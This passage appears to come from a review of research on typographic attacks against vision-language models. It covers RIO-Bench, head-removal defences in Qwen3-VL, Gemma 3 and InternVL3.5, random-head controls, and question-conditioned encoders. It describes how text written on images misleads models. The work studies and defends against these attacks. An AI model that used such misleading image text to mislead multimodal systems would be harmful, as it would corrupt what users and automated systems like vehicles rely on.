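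### A benchmark that sometimes requires reading

A model that ignored all writing could do very well on the usual attack tests. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) introduces RIO-Bench, which is designed to prevent this. Some of its questions are about objects and others about text, with both clean and attacked images, so a model has to ignore writing in some cases and read it in others.

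In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda and colleagues report that neither strong multimodal models nor existing defences balance robustness to typographic attacks with the ability to read text well. They argue that defences such as the learned projection and Defense-Prefix gain robustness by making a model less sensitive to text regardless of the task, which limits its usefulness for reading. They propose instead training a model on data like theirs so that it learns to use the question to decide when text matters.

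### Removing heads from seven models

In their July 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues applied their label-free head selection to the encoders of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. Their score normally measures what a head passes to the class token. These encoders don't have one, so the team used the first patch token, from the top left corner of the image. They considered it a likely substitute because vision transformers are known to store information about the whole image in redundant patches. That is plausible, but the results don't establish that this patch plays the same role in every encoder.

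They then set the chosen heads' outputs to zero and tested the models on RIO-Bench's attacked multiple-choice questions about objects. The table shows average accuracy over the easy, medium and hard questions.

| Model | Unedited | Heads removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 62.95% | 63.92% | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.11% | 71.69% | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 64.98% | 66.11% | +1.1 |
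| Gemma 3 4B | 44.35% | 46.07% | +1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.24% | 49.78% | +1.5 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 58.24% | 58.47% | +0.2 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 53.07% | 53.08% | 0.0 |

The abstract calls these "substantial gains", which is hard to justify. In the same paper, muting heads in CLIP raised object accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 23 points. Even after the edit, Gemma 12B's accuracy on RIO-Bench is about 45 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones, where it answers about 95% of questions correctly. The edit changed accuracy on clean images by only −0.3 to +0.6 points. But Liu and colleagues report no results for the questions that require reading, so they haven't used the benchmark for its main purpose, which is to test both abilities together.

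### Random heads as a control

The November follow-up by Liu and colleagues is more cautious. They chose heads using dictionaries trained on each model's own encoder. As a control for Gemma 12B, they removed the same number of random heads from each layer. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 3,166.

| Questions | Unedited | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
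| Clean | 3,000 | 2,996 | 2,986 |
| Easy, attacked | 1,605 | 1,636 | 1,641 |
| Medium, attacked | 1,539 | 1,572 | 1,571 |
| Hard, attacked | 1,477 | 1,485 | 1,457 |

With the chosen heads removed, the model answered 31 more easy questions and 33 more medium questions correctly than the unedited model. To check whether the choice of heads mattered, the team also removed random heads, which gave gains of 36 and 32. The improvement on these questions therefore can't be credited to finding the text-reading heads. Perhaps almost any small disturbance of these layers makes the attack word slightly less influential.

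On the hard questions, removing the chosen heads led to 28 more correct answers than removing random heads, but only 8 more than leaving the model unedited. The remaining difference of 20 arises because removing random heads made the model worse. The result is better evidence that the chosen heads are safe to remove than that removing them protects the model.

Even that conclusion rests on a single random draw, and in CLIP the effect of muting random heads varied enormously across twenty draws. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the difference between chosen and random heads on the hard questions. However, the published counts suggest that this test used the gated version of their defence, which got 1,495 hard questions right and mutes a chosen head only when its output is unusually large. If so, the p-value reflects the effect of the gate as well as the choice of heads.

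Repeated evaluations of the same model also differ by up to 0.8 points, or about 25 questions. In an earlier run for the November paper, removing the chosen heads from Gemma 12B improved accuracy on the easy questions by 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 in the run with the control. Liu and colleagues now describe the effect as modest and do not claim that their way of choosing heads is better in multimodal models.

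### Why do the three families differ?

The November paper also compares the 8B versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 with Gemma 12B.

| Model | Correct on clean questions, unedited | Answers gained on easy, medium and hard questions | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3,010 | +67, +64, +54 | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,000 | +31, +33, +8 | 1.6% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 3,019 | −3, +1, −2 | none |

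The last column reports the gap between clean and attacked questions as the loss caused by the attack, which assumes that the questions are otherwise equally difficult.

The evidence that removing heads helps is strongest for Qwen. Its improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, since even the gated version, which gained slightly less, differed significantly from the unedited model (p < 10⁻¹³). Removing the heads also caused no loss on clean questions. But the paper reports no random control for Qwen, so the gain may not depend on removing reading heads in particular. The gain is also small, with more than nine-tenths of Qwen's loss under attack remaining.

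Gating brings Gemma's total gain to 104 answers, compared with 72 when the heads are always off. This difference could be chance (p = 0.20), and the team chose the gate's threshold using half of the easy questions. For Qwen, keeping the heads always off works slightly better.

InternVL doesn't benefit from either version, although the gate mutes about 1.8 of its 9 chosen heads per image. Liu and colleagues suggest that InternVL has less to gain because it is already more robust. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen resists the attacks better than InternVL and still improves the most. Liu and colleagues also mention InternVL's adapter, which converts the encoder's output for the language model, as a possible cause.

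The choice of heads in InternVL is also unstable. The team trained the dictionaries twice and divided the number of heads selected both times by the number selected at least once. This ratio was 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer but only 0.25 in the deepest. For Gemma and Qwen, the selections were identical or differed by a single head. InternVL may have no small group of reading heads, or the method may fail to find them.

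### Letting the question decide

A fixed edit to the encoder applies equally to every image and question, but some tasks require a model to read one piece of writing and ignore another. For example, a self-driving car should obey "no left turn" on a road sign but ignore the same words on a poster. Liu and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a reason for their work, but they test multimodal models only with multiple-choice questions about images.

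*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image. The researchers tested it on pictures of one ImageNet category with the name of another written on them. Depending on the instruction, the embedding could represent either the picture or the text. The comparison models' ImageNet accuracy under attack was 48.31%, and telling the new encoder to ignore the text made it more robust. Such an encoder could still read text when a question requires it, if the system gives it the right instruction.

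Lu and colleagues edit image text that is irrelevant to the question and leave the encoder unchanged. They found that attacks work mainly through the meaning of the added text rather than its appearance.
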